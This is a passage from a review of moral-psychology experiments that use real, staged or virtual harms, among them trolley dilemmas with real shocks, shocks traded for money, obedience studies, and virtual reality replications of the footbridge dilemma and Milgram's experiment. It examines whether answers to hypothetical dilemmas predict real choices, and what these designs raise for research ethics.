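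Suspicion can also carry over from one experiment to the next. Colman and colleagues cite research by Epley and Huff in which people who had been deceived stayed more suspicious for several months. They ask whether anyone who knows about Milgram would believe in a shock machine now. At least one Decider in Pain versus Gain did, despite thinking of Milgram during the instructions, and explained, "I thought you couldn't do that anymore so I knew these shocks were real." Other participants may conclude from what they know of research ethics that the shocks are fake. Researchers therefore have to measure belief in each new experiment or use real harm mild enough for volunteers to accept.

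## Experiments with small real harms and losses

After the mouse study, Bostyn's group replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. An ethics board could accept this because the shocks were safe and the recipients had agreed to them. Other researchers have given choices real consequences by putting small sums of money at stake, or by letting participants prevent a harm that was going to happen anyway. Each of these methods has a scientific drawback, because it removes something that makes the original dilemmas hard.

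### Real shocks in a trolley dilemma

In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes an experiment in which participants first answered traditional dilemmas. These included a version of the trolley problem and a question about whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout when the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. Two weeks later, each participant entered a room where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them were about to receive a painful shock. The participant could let that happen, or approach the third person, make eye contact and press a shoulder button that redirected the shock to that person. The participant then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again.

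*Beyond Hypotheticals* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, reported one study with 438 participants. Some had to act up close, and others could redirect the shock from a distance. The later version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, adds a second study that varied the gender of the three people, bringing the total to 794 participants. This version appeared in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where Doliński had found very little research on behaviour.

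Neither distance nor gender significantly affected what people did. If about half of the 438 people were in each distance condition, the first study could easily have missed a difference of up to eight or nine percentage points. Its result is therefore compatible with a small effect of distance, but not with one as large as the contrast between the switch and footbridge stories would suggest. That comparison is limited, though, because pressing a button on someone's shoulder is much gentler than pushing him off a bridge.

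In both versions of the paper, answers to the hypothetical dilemmas predicted the real choices. The later abstract calls the prediction moderate, whereas Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in his essay. These descriptions are compatible, because a correlation of 0.3, for example, would count as moderate in much of psychology but accounts for only 9% of the variation between people.

The two-week gap makes the result more impressive. In the mouse study, a delay of at least a week was one possible reason why the ratings did not significantly predict who pressed the button. Here, answers predicted behaviour despite a similar delay, which makes it more likely that the mouse study missed a real link because it was too small.

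Real shocks also reduce the problem of disbelief. Participants might still have had doubts the first time, but by the second round they had watched people being hurt. A limitation is that the three people were confederates who had agreed to the pain. Given the argument about consent, their agreement probably weakened the objection to hurting one person to spare two. Participants also had nothing to gain from either option.

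### Motives and second choices

Some participants explained their choices in ways philosophers would expect, saying that one person suffering is better than two or that it is wrong to actively hurt anyone. Other explanations fit neither view. Some participants left the pair to be shocked because, they said, two people in pain at least have each other. Classifying these participants by their choice alone would make them deontological, although they were thinking about how much people would suffer. Others said that fate had decided who sat where and that they did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim. These explanations support Quinlan and Cohen's complaint that a choice doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. However, they are self-reports, and participants may have constructed some of them afterwards.

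About a third of participants changed their decision in the second round, mostly to spread the pain fairly across the three people. Bostyn writes that knowing someone's first decision "told us nothing" about the second. Two thirds of people made the same decision twice, but whether he is right depends on how popular each option was. If nearly everyone prefers the same option, most people will repeat their decision even when the two decisions are unrelated.

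Suppose a share *p* of participants chooses the more popular option in each round. If the choices are unrelated, the share who switch is 2*p*(1 − *p*). The table compares this with the 35% who switched in the first study.

| Share choosing the more popular option each time | Switching if the choices are unrelated | What 35% switching would then mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | People tended to repeat their first choice |
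| 65% | 46% | People tended to repeat their first choice |
| 77% | 35% | The first choice did not help predict the second |
| 84% | 27% | People tended to reverse their first choice |

Bostyn's remark is therefore exactly right if about 77% of participants in each round chose the more popular option. If that option's share differed between rounds, at *p* and *q*, unrelated choices would produce 35% switching only when (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1) = 0.30. So the remark can't be accurate if either round split evenly, and it requires the same option to have been chosen by at least 65% of participants in each round.

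Even then, individuals were not choosing at random. Imagine 100 participants, of whom 77 shock the single person in the first round and 23 let the pair be shocked. If choices in the two rounds are unrelated and the split stays the same, about 18 people from each group switch, which is less than a quarter of the first group but more than three quarters of the second. Switching for the sake of fairness reduces the total pain for someone in the second group, since only one person is shocked this time, but someone in the first group has to accept more total pain to be fair. A lack of correlation across the whole sample could therefore conceal some people who stick to a rule and others who deliberately alternate.

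Most vignettes leave out this kind of history and describe a single choice among people to whom nothing has happened yet. The second round suggests that many people want to know who has already suffered, and they can't learn that from the number of victims. It also suggests that a single real choice is a poor measure of someone's principles, so researchers should not expect even a very good questionnaire to predict that choice closely.

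### Shocks traded for money

*Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much money people would give up to reduce the number of painful shocks that they or an anonymous stranger would receive. Most people gave up more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, a preference that later papers call "hyperaltruism".

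*Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* describes one such task. Volunteers arrive in pairs, and the experimenters randomly assign one to be the "decider" and the other the "receiver". On each trial, the decider chooses between more shocks with a larger profit and fewer shocks with a smaller one. Both people know about the shocks and consent to them. The experimenters excluded pregnant women, people with a history of neurological or psychiatric disorders, people who had studied psychology for more than two years, and anyone who had taken part in a shock experiment before. These exclusions protect volunteers and reduce suspicion, but they make the sample less like the general population.

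Crockett's group summarises each person's choices with a mathematical model, which *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* explains. In its simplest form, the value of choosing the more harmful option is

*V* = (1 − *κ*)*m* − *κs*

where *m* is the extra money, *s* is the number of extra shocks and *κ* (kappa) is the person's aversion to causing harm, from 0 to 1. Someone with a *κ* of 0 cares only about money, and someone with a *κ* of 1 cares only about shocks. The model gives each person one *κ* for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the receiver.

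The person is indifferent when *V* is zero, that is, when the money per shock equals *κ*/(1 − *κ*). Suppose money is measured in pounds and a volunteer's *κ* is 0.2 for shocks to herself and 0.3 for shocks to a stranger. She would accept a shock to herself for anything over 25p, but would want at least 43p to let the stranger receive one. Hyperaltruism means requiring more money to let a stranger be shocked than to be shocked oneself.

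This result seems to contradict the Pain versus Gain experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, in which people kept most of their money and let a stranger receive shocks. But that experiment didn't measure how much people would pay to avoid a shock themselves. They paid about 37p per shock on average to spare the stranger, which would be generous if they would have paid only 20p to spare themselves. Without that comparison, experimenters can't tell whether someone who pays little is indifferent to other people's pain or just doesn't think a mild shock is very bad.

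Hyperaltruism also depends on how the experimenter frames the choice. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* replicated the finding that people forgo money to spare others, but found them strongly unwilling to take shocks themselves for someone else's benefit. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* reports that the preference for sparing the stranger effectively disappeared when the money at stake was a loss instead of a gain. This may be because people dislike profiting from a stranger's pain but feel more entitled to protect what they have. The original result doesn't show that people generally care more about strangers than about themselves.

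The same pattern appears in hypothetical choices. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, online participants imagined trading money against shocks in a laboratory. They chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when the shocks would go to someone else and in 37% when they would receive the shocks themselves. Because the real and imagined tasks were separate experiments, we can't tell from them whether people would pay the same amount in both.

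Some versions of the task also bring deception back. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes an experiment in which participants went through a sham draw for roles and a confederate always became the receiver. Experimenters need fewer volunteers this way because every participant can be a decider. However, they lose one of the main advantages of using real shocks, which is not having to mislead anyone.

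### Real shocks under orders

Emilie Caspar, who wrote the 2025 review with Vives, has used real shocks to study obedience. Her group introduced the method in 2016 and extended it in *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018). Volunteers took turns as "commander", "agent" and "victim". In some trials the commander ordered the agent to give the victim a painful shock, and in others the agent chose freely.

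The main question was whether people who follow orders feel less responsible for what they do. Milgram had suggested that obedient people hand responsibility to the authority. *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* explains that Caspar's group used an indirect measure because people who have just hurt someone have an obvious motive to say they were only following orders. When people act voluntarily, they tend to perceive the interval between their action and its effect as shorter than it is, an effect called intentional or temporal binding. An agent presses a key, something happens a fraction of a second later, and the agent estimates the delay. A longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions.

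Caspar and colleagues found that agents had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Commanders also had a weaker sense of agency when they made someone else act. If both results carry over to real hierarchies, an order can leave nobody feeling fully responsible for the harm. However, sense of agency was inferred from time estimates, which are only indirect evidence about responsibility. They can show that obeying feels different from choosing, but not that this difference makes people obey.

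A later brain-scanning study, *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, gives more detail about the precautions. Both members of each pair consented. The shocks were real, and the experimenters set them individually to be mildly painful. The agent lay in the scanner and saw live video of the victim's hand, while the victim sat in an adjacent room with the experimenter. Spoken instructions told the agent to give a shock, not to give one, or to decide freely. The experimenters used recordings so that they could time the instructions precisely. They did not tell the participants this, and they made four slightly different versions of each sentence so that the instructions would seem live.

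In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants gave orders to deliver shocks and earned a small sum for each shock. Sometimes they decided what to order, and sometimes they only passed on the experimenter's instruction. Another person or a robot that did not look human carried out the order. The intermediary role comes closer than Milgram's procedure to the position of people in the middle of an organisation, who neither make the decision nor carry it out.

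Swapping roles makes these experiments easier to justify, because everyone who gives shocks also risks receiving them, but it also changes the moral situation. An agent who has already been the victim may retaliate or feel that the two of them are even, while one who has yet to be the victim has a reason to be gentle. Bostyn's second round suggests that such considerations matter to people. Milgram's learner never got to give shocks, and most victims of people who follow orders never get to reverse roles either, so experiments with swapped roles may underestimate or overestimate obedience when the harm goes only one way.

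### Meals and prize money

Some researchers avoid causing pain altogether. In the orphanage experiment, the threatened harm was the loss of a meal that the experimenters had already set aside for a child. Colman and colleagues report that British participants were 18 percentage points more likely than Chinese participants to predict that they would click the switch, and 31 points more likely to click it when the meals were real. The vignette correctly indicated which group would intervene more often but understated the difference between them.

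Results about meals or money may not apply to pain. Colman and colleagues cite evidence that people judge hypothetical trolley problems about economic losses much as they judge ones about deaths. They also cite evidence that people's preferences for redistributing pain differ from those for redistributing money. Losing money may therefore be a good substitute for injury in research on judgement but a worse one in research on behaviour.

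In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, the same three researchers, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), also tested whether a more realistic story brings moral judgements closer to those about a real event. They started from the known finding that, in the switch case, more people approve of diverting the train when a passenger does it than when a bystander does. In their first study, 1,215 people read either a train story or a story about a game show. In the game show, a rolling ball was about to knock out five contestants, who would lose their winnings. Peter, either another contestant or an audience member, could send the ball towards one contestant instead.

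On a seven-point scale of believability, readers rated the train at 3.16, a game show with £200,000 prizes at 4.18 and one with £10 prizes at 4.45. With the train, readers approved more when Peter was already involved in the situation, but with the £200,000 game show they approved more when he was only watching. The £10 version showed the same tendency, but the difference was not statistically significant.

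Gold and colleagues then ran the game in a laboratory with real participants and real winnings. The effect of role returned to the direction found in the train story when people judged what the person at the button ought to do, but disappeared when they judged whether the act was morally right. So for the "ought" question, the outlandish train story was a better guide to the real event than the believable game show was. This counts against the idea that researchers can fix vignettes by making them more realistic. But it is only one case, and the participants were judging someone else's decision, so the result doesn't show what they would have done themselves.

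### The Payoff-Trolley game

In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) gave each of 301 online participants a $1 bonus and showed them pictures of a trolley heading for money bags, each of which was another participant's bonus. Participants could pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track. The 15 scenarios covered every combination of none, one, three or five bags on each track, except two empty tracks. The person who made the decision always kept the $1.

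Some scenarios pose no real dilemma. If three bags are on the main track and none are on the side track, pulling the lever saves three people's money without destroying anyone else's. If one bag is on the main track and three are on the side track, pulling the lever destroys more money than doing nothing, which is wrong under both utilitarian reasoning and a rule against harming people. Dickinson calls this an immoral act of commission, and calls leaving the trolley on course when diverting it would destroy fewer bonuses an immoral act of omission. The second label is questionable when both tracks hold bags, because a person who refuses to take one innocent stranger's dollar to save the dollars of five others is following a familiar moral rule.

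The percentages Dickinson gives for two halves of his sample imply that 261 of the 301 participants (87%) minimised the losses in all six scenarios where both tracks had bags but one had more. Only 14 ever left the trolley on course when pulling the lever would have saved more bonuses. Most people seem to have decided by comparing the number of losses, probably because taking a dollar from a stranger seems much less wrong than killing him.

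The participants had all answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas for Dickinson four or five years earlier. He tested whether people whose old answers put them in a given category were more likely to fall into it again when the money was real. The differences below are adjusted for age, sex, sleepiness, concern for others' payoffs and reasoning test scores.

| What the person did | Increase in probability if they had done the same hypothetically | One-tailed p-value |
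|---|---|---|
| Left the trolley on course at least once when that did more damage | 18 points | .035 |
| Pulled the lever at least once when that did equal or greater damage | 13 points | .072 |
| Pulled the lever at least once when that did greater damage | 5 points | Not significant |
| Minimised losses in every scenario with unequal numbers | 13 points | .003 |
| Minimised losses in every such scenario with bags on both tracks | 7 points | .058 |

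Remarkably, some connection remained after four or five years and a change from lives to dollars. But the clearest link, in the fourth row, comes from a category that includes the scenarios with an empty track. Anyone who pays attention and doesn't want to waste other people's money gets those right, so some of the link may reflect how carefully people answer surveys. The fifth row is the closest to a trolley problem, and its result narrowly missed significance even on the one-tailed test Dickinson had planned in advance.

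Dickinson also had personality scores from the earlier study. "Dark" traits such as sadism and psychopathy and "light" ones such as faith in humanity had predicted hypothetical choices in that study, but they did little to predict real ones. In one of the few exceptions, people with darker personalities were unexpectedly less likely to let the trolley do more damage. In the mouse study, too, psychopathic traits were related to approval of utilitarian options in hypothetical dilemmas but not significantly to pressing the button. Few people in either experiment made the unpopular choice, so a modest effect of personality would have been hard to detect.

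A better predictor was cognitive reflection, which researchers measure with puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. For each extra puzzle they solved out of six, participants were about three percentage points more likely to minimise losses every time. But when Dickinson went back to his earlier data, he found that better puzzle-solvers had been less likely to give consistently utilitarian answers about lives. Perhaps careful thinkers see a serious objection to killing one person to save others but little objection to moving a one-dollar loss. If so, the game measures something different from the dilemma it imitates.

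### Dilemma answers and dishonesty

Vignettes might also reveal general dispositions that affect other kinds of behaviour. *Prediction of dishonest behavior using the CNI model of moral dilemma judgment* (2022) tested this in a registered report, for which a journal reviews the research plan before seeing any results. The researchers used the CNI model to score people's sensitivity to norms and to consequences, then tested whether the scores predicted dishonesty for personal profit in one study and for the greater good in another.

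The researchers found strong support for the links they had predicted between sensitivity to norms and dishonest behaviour, but none for the idea that people who are sensitive to consequences would be more willing to cheat for a good cause. This is evidence that answers to dilemmas about killing can help predict a quite different kind of conduct. It also suggests why a simple count of utilitarian answers often predicts behaviour poorly, since the count combines sensitivity to norms, which mattered here, with sensitivity to consequences, which apparently did not.

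All participants received the larger of two possible payments, whatever they did. This was considerate, because it prevented honest people from losing out. But it meant that the experimenters deceived participants about the stakes, so strictly speaking the study used staged consequences.

### Choices that probably won't count

In many experiments described as having real consequences, researchers carry out only a small fraction of the choices people make. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* describes a money-for-shocks task in which participants knew that the experimenters would carry out only one trial, picked at random. In the Payoff-Trolley game, Dickinson told participants that he would draw one scenario and a group of people, and then one decision-maker from that group. If he drew only one group, only one of the 4,515 decisions had consequences.

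Economists defend this practice by arguing that participants don't know which choice will count, so they should treat each one as though it will. The argument works if participants care only about consequences, because a low chance that a choice will count reduces the expected consequences of every option by the same proportion. Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, consider people who also care about the decision itself, such as someone who thinks it wrong even to choose to hurt a stranger. The chance that a choice takes effect can change what these people choose.

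Suppose a woman can earn £5 by letting a stranger receive ten shocks. The stranger's pain would bother her as much as losing £3, and having chosen to cause it would bother her as much as losing £1. If her choice is certain to take effect, she comes out £1 ahead by taking the money. If it has only a one in a hundred chance of taking effect, the average benefit of the money after subtracting the stranger's pain falls from £2 to 2p, but having made the choice would still bother her as much as losing £1, so she spares the stranger.

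A low chance that any one choice will count could make people look kinder in experiments than they would be if every choice counted. It might also help explain hyperaltruism. Many people think it wrong to choose pain for a stranger but not for themselves, so that low chance would raise the price they put on the stranger's pain but not the price they put on their own. Experimenters could test this by varying the chance that a trial will count. The human shock dilemma largely avoids the problem, since participants saw the result of their first choice.

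### Deaths that would have happened anyway

No volunteer can consent to being killed in an experiment, but economists have put the lives of mice at stake. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Germany €10 if they would let a healthy young mouse be gassed. The mice were surplus from laboratory breeding, and laboratories would have killed them all without the experiment. When a participant turned down the money, the experimenters paid for the mouse to live out its life. When people decided alone, 46% were willing to let the mouse die for €10. In a market where a buyer and a seller could split €20 by agreeing to the mouse's death, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less.

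The experiment could only reduce the number of mice that died, which makes it easier to defend than one that breeds mice to be killed. In Foot's terms, a participant who takes the money fails to help a mouse that was already doomed, which is less serious than injuring one that was safe. But a participant who doesn't consider that the mouse would die by default may still experience the choice as killing. The percentage who took the money could therefore measure willingness to kill or unwillingness to rescue, depending on what participants understood.

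In *Delayed Negative Effects of Prosocial Spending on Happiness* (Falk and Graeber, 2020), each participant either received €100 or triggered a €350 donation that would save one human life on average. Participants chose between two lotteries over these outcomes, one of which gave a better chance of saving a life. Because chance decided the outcome, some people who chose the generous lottery received the money, and some who chose the selfish one saved a life. This let Falk and Graeber separate the effect of the outcome from differences between the people who would choose it. A month later, people who had received the money were happier than those who had saved a life, even among those who had chosen the generous lottery.

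Nobody was worse off than if the experiment had never happened, just as no child in the orphanage could lose a regular meal. The experimenters had enough money to save every mouse or pay for every donation, and a critic could object that they chose to make some lives depend on a stranger's decision. But anyone who offers to match other people's gifts to charity does the same, and few people think such offers wrong. The scientific limitations are more serious. The person who might die is a statistic whom the participant will never meet, and neither experiment was designed to test whether people's stated choices match their real ones.

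The table sets these designs beside the two main experiments with staged harm. "Consent" refers to the people or animals who could be harmed.

| Design | Who could be harmed | Stake | Consent | Deception | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain versus Gain | A confederate | Shocks against £20 or more | Yes | Films of earlier shocks, shown as live | People kept £12.52 on average; readers of a short description said £1.53 |
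| Mouse dilemma | Five mice or one | A painful shock | Not possible | No mouse received a shock | 84% pressed the button; 66% of those who imagined it said they would |
| Human shock dilemma | Two people or one | A painful shock | Yes | Victims were confederates, but the shocks were real | Hypothetical answers moderately predicted choices; about a third switched |
| Shocks for money | A stranger or the chooser | Painful shocks against profit | Yes | A confederate as receiver in some versions | Most people gave up more money to spare the stranger |
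| Shocks under orders | Another volunteer, with roles swapped | Painful shocks | Yes | Recorded orders in the scanner study | People had a weaker sense of agency under orders |
| Orphanage meals | Five children or one | An extra meal | No | None | 80% of British and 49% of Chinese participants clicked; 91% and 73% said they would |
| Payoff-Trolley game | Other participants | $1 bonuses | Joined the same study | None | Hypothetical answers predicted some choices; personality mostly did not |
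| Dishonesty studies | Nobody in particular | Money | Not applicable | Everyone received the larger payment | Sensitivity to norms predicted dishonesty; sensitivity to consequences did not |
| Surplus mice | One mouse | Its life against €10 | Not possible | None | 46% would let the mouse die when deciding alone |
| Life-saving donation | An unknown patient | A life, on average, against €100 | No | None | People were happier a month later if they had received the money |

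## Moral choices in virtual reality

Virtual reality (VR) lets researchers simulate deaths that no ethics board would allow them to risk in real life. The participant wears a headset or sits in a room with screens for walls, and a computer redraws the scene as the participant's head moves. In a VR version of the trolley problem, participants can see the people on the track, hear them shout, and have a few seconds to decide and physically act, whereas a vignette leaves much of this to the imagination. Participants still know from the start that nobody will be hurt.

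VR therefore makes a choice more vivid without giving it real consequences. In a VR footbridge dilemma, the man appears within arm's reach, but he is only simulated. A choice can also have real consequences without being vivid, as in the orphanage experiment, where the victims were distant. Comparing VR with text can show whether seeing the scene and having to act changes people's choices, but not what they would choose if someone could really be hurt.

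### Pushing the man off the bridge

*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) put the footbridge dilemma into VR. In its first study, 40 psychology students were randomly assigned to a VR group of 20 or a text group of 20. The VR group put on headsets and found themselves on a bridge behind a large man. A voice warned them that a train was coming and later explained that pushing the man would derail it. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and then saw the result. The text group read the same dilemma among nine others. They had ten seconds to say whether pushing was morally acceptable and another ten to say whether they would do it.

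In VR, 14 of the 20 students (70%) pushed the man. In the text group, four (20%) called pushing him acceptable and two (10%) said they would do it. The second study, with 60 members of the public, had a similar result: 19 of 30 (63%) pushed in VR, while in the text group three of 30 (10%) called it acceptable and three (10%) said they would do it. Since so few readers said they would push, the gap between text and VR isn't only a difference between judging an act and choosing it.

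Francis and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. Experience of video games did not predict who pushed, and another 40 students gave similar answers to written dilemmas whether they used a joystick or a keyboard. The influence of the voice is harder to rule out. The written version said that the stranger would die and the five would be saved, but the voice mentioned only saving people. It also told participants that the choice was theirs, but that if they were going to push, they should do it now. A student with a joystick and ten seconds left could easily have taken that as a cue to act.

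In the second study, the VR group also scored much higher on a measure of psychopathic traits, despite random assignment. That probably doesn't explain the result, because the two groups in the first study had identical average scores and the gap was just as large.

### How consistent the shift is

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of them empirical and three conceptual or methodological, and concludes that people choose the utilitarian option more often in VR than in text. But of the six studies it cites for this when summing up, only two collected text answers for comparison. The other four put every participant in VR, and a high percentage of utilitarian choices there doesn't establish a shift, because most people also approve of flipping the switch in the text version of the trolley problem.

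Experiments that used both formats provide better evidence. Patil and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people the same switch-type dilemmas in text and in VR. On average, participants chose the utilitarian option 76% of the time in text and 95% in VR. The difference was larger among people who read the dilemmas first, some of whom did in VR what they had earlier called inappropriate. People who started in VR tended to make the same choices in text.

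The table gives the results of nine comparisons from the review. They include three later experiments on the footbridge dilemma by Francis, Terbeck and their colleagues. The first used a robotic arm (2017), the second examined drinking (*Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, 2019), and the third examined people's reasons (*Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality*, 2021). The other comparisons are from Niforatos and Vourvopoulos (2020), Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) and Liu and colleagues (2025).

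| Experiment | Dilemma | People | Utilitarian in VR | Utilitarian in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Switch type | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Francis and colleagues, students | Footbridge | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Francis and colleagues, public | Footbridge | 60 | 63% | 10% |
| Robotic arm | Footbridge | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| Alcohol (average of three groups) | Footbridge | 48 | 71% | 13% |
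| Niforatos and Vourvopoulos | Switch type | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| People's reasons | Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues, pushing | Footbridge | 82 | 53% | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues | Both types | 60 | 36% | 18% |

All nine differences are in the same direction, so the shift is probably real for trolley-type dilemmas. Its size is much less certain, since the gaps range from 5 to 58 percentage points. With 107 people in two roughly equal groups, even a gap of 12 points could be due to chance. Five of the nine comparisons come from one network of researchers, although Maćkiewicz and colleagues found a large gap independently. In Liu and colleagues' study, VR doubled the share of utilitarian choices, but most people still refused the sacrifice.

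The shift is weakest in driving dilemmas. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) varied separately whether people read about a collision or saw a realistic scene, and whether they used an ordinary screen or a headset. Neither change much affected whom people chose to spare. In a driving simulator, Samuel and colleagues (2020) gave people two seconds to choose between hitting five pedestrians and hitting one, and only 43% spared the five. But when the alternative was to hit nobody, only 62.5% avoided the five. Nobody has a moral reason to drive into five people instead of an empty space, so many of these drivers probably didn't react in time.

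### Why people choose differently

Francis and colleagues tentatively explained their result with Cushman's theory that people attach value to both actions and outcomes. In a written dilemma, pushing a man seems terrible and the five deaths are abstract. In VR, people can see the five, so their deaths count for more.

Two later experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's review don't fit this account well. Maćkiewicz and colleagues changed how conspicuous the deaths were and let some participants sacrifice the person on the bridge with a gesture instead of a push. Neither change significantly affected what people did. In the robotic-arm experiment, participants couldn't see the victims, yet 54% made the utilitarian choice.

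*Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality* reports that, when explaining their choices, people who had been in VR more often mentioned what would happen to those involved, while people who had read the dilemma more often mentioned abstract principles or consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law. This fits the idea that VR draws attention to the victims, but people may have worked out their reasons after choosing.

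Measurements of emotion haven't settled the matter either. Dual-process theory links emotion with refusing to inflict harm. As the theory predicts, Navarrete and colleagues (2012) found that people with higher arousal made fewer utilitarian choices in VR, but Patil and colleagues found the opposite. Francis and colleagues found no significant link with heart rate. But they took the second reading after the crash, so it may partly reflect the shock of seeing someone die.

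VR may also make people more willing to act because their actions have no real consequences. Niforatos and Vourvopoulos included a dilemma about torturing a captured bomber to find his bombs. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, participants in VR used physical torture much more, and psychological pressure less, when they were told he was plotting another attack. It is hard to see why greater concern for victims would make people prefer physical methods. Researchers could test whether the lack of consequences matters by using a version of the footbridge dilemma in which pushing the man saves nobody. Salagean and colleagues (2024) used a similar control in a driving simulation, and participants chose the harmful action more often when it saved others. So people don't simply do whatever the equipment allows, but the study's sample of 17 is too small to show how much the equipment matters.

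### Milgram's experiment with a virtual learner

*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) tested whether people respond to a virtual victim as they would to a real one. A real experimenter sat beside each participant and told them to give a virtual woman, the Learner, a stronger shock after each wrong answer, up to 20 shocks. Twenty-three participants could see her behind a partition, where she flinched and protested that she had never agreed to this. Another 11 saw her only briefly at the start and then received her answers as text, without protests.

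All 11 participants in the text group gave every shock. Of the 23 who could see the virtual woman receiving the shocks, six stopped early, three of them just before the last shock. If seeing her made no difference, there would still be about a 7.5% chance that all six came from the visible group, so this result alone is weak evidence. But 12 of the 23 said they had wanted to stop, compared with one of the 11, a statistically significant difference. Slater and colleagues also excluded someone who had stopped after five shocks, so their figures may understate how many people refused.

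Skin conductance, which rises with arousal, was higher in the visible group, especially at the later shocks. Average heart rate in that group rose from 70 beats per minute at rest to 78 by the end, whereas in the text group it rose at first and then fell back.

When the Learner went silent, participants who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring the silence an incorrect answer, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Eight of them read the question out again. Someone merely disturbed by an unpleasant film would have no reason to give a character more time. Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew explicitly that she wasn't real but responded as though they were hurting her.

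Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018), in *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, measured one kind of help more carefully. They recorded 40 male students reading out the possible answers to a virtual man, the Learner. The correct word was in capitals, which might make people say it louder, so another 20 men read the same lists with no Learner present. The students reading to the Learner emphasised the correct word more than this second group did, apparently to help him avoid a shock, but only six of the 40 asked to quit.

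These experiments are roughly comparable to Milgram's version in which the learner sat in the same room. In that version, 40% of participants continued to the end. In the VR experiments, 74% of those who could see the Learner and 85% of the students did so, although the experimenters put less pressure on them. The virtual Learners' protests may have been less upsetting than the real actor's, and the experiments were more than forty years apart. Still, the contrast suggests that people can show stress and concern much as they would with a real victim but be more willing to continue, perhaps because they can remind themselves that nobody is in pain, as one participant said she had to keep doing.

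### Whether virtual choices predict real ones

SISSA, the institute behind the experiment by Patil and colleagues, publicised it in *Easier said than done* with the claim that people might be far more utilitarian "in real situations" than researchers had believed. Researchers who run such experiments are often more careful. Francis and colleagues say they don't aim to predict real-life behaviour, and Navarrete and colleagues call VR an intermediate step, because real actions have legal, social and emotional consequences that virtual ones lack.

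*Development of an ecological, immersive approach to socio-moral reasoning assessment* (Neveu et al., 2026) uses two terms that clarify the disagreement. Verisimilitude is how closely a task resembles the demands of everyday life, and veridicality is how well its scores relate to measures that predict what people do in everyday life. VR has more verisimilitude than a paragraph of text, but this doesn't guarantee veridicality. Neveu and colleagues tested both with a VR task for 62 adolescents. Scores on the task correlated with helpful behaviour as measured by a questionnaire, so even this test compared VR with another form of self-report.

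The few experiments with staged or real harm provide only indirect support for the claim that VR is realistic. The mouse dilemma showed the same shift towards utilitarian choices as VR, but the orphanage experiment, in which real meals were at stake, showed the reverse. Anyone who cites the mouse dilemma as evidence that VR is realistic also has to explain the orphanage result.

VR also resembles vignettes in that people seem more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, which may not be true of real choices. Kissel and colleagues (2023) tested 33 people using headsets at home, and everyone flipped the switch but only 60% pushed the man. The orphanage and human shock experiments, which used real choices, found no significant difference in behaviour between a close, physical act and a more distant one. The comparison is rough, because losing a meal or receiving a shock is much less serious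 than falling in front of a train.

A direct test would give the same people one dilemma in text, in VR and with a mild real harm, then check whether their text or VR choices better predicted what they did when the harm was real. Going by Pucci and Gagliardi's summaries, none of the 26 empirical papers did this. Until someone does, the belief that VR choices are closer than text choices to real ones is a reasonable guess about stress and hesitation, but little more than a guess about the choice itself.

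Virtual people don't always affect participants as real people do. People reject sacrifices more often when they think others are watching, but *You can’t judge me!* reports that a virtual observer had no detectable effect on the moral judgements of 62 participants.

### When a simulation is too realistic

Slater and colleagues presented VR as a way to resume research that ethical objections had stopped. VR removes the objection that Milgram deceived participants about the victim, because participants know that the Learner isn't real. But critics also objected to the distress Milgram caused participants, and VR can still upset them. In Slater and colleagues' study, all the participants who saw the Learner reported negative feelings afterwards, some at the thought of what it would have been like if she were real.

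Researchers have had to limit their VR experiments because the rules against pressuring a distressed participant applied even though there was no victim. When participants hesitated, Slater's experimenter said it would be best to continue but reminded them twice that they could stop. Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues used only the first of Milgram's four prods, and they say they left out the other three for ethical reasons.

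Ramirez and LaBarge (2018), whom Pucci and Gagliardi discuss, propose an "Equivalence Principle": if it would be wrong to give someone an experience in reality, it would be wrong to give them a virtual version that they respond to as if it were real. The principle needs careful handling, because putting a trainee pilot in a real crash would be wrong mainly because the pilot could die, while a simulated crash is useful training. The important question is whether the experience itself would do harm without the physical danger, as it might to someone who believes, even briefly, that he has just killed a man.

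Ramirez and LaBarge later argued that an unconvincing VR dilemma reveals little about real behaviour, and that researchers shouldn't put people through a fully convincing one. Ramirez considers current versions unconvincing, partly because participants don't know why they are on a bridge, and a voice from nowhere suggests killing someone. Slater and colleagues share the concern about fully convincing simulations, saying the ethical issue would return if people could no longer tell VR from reality.

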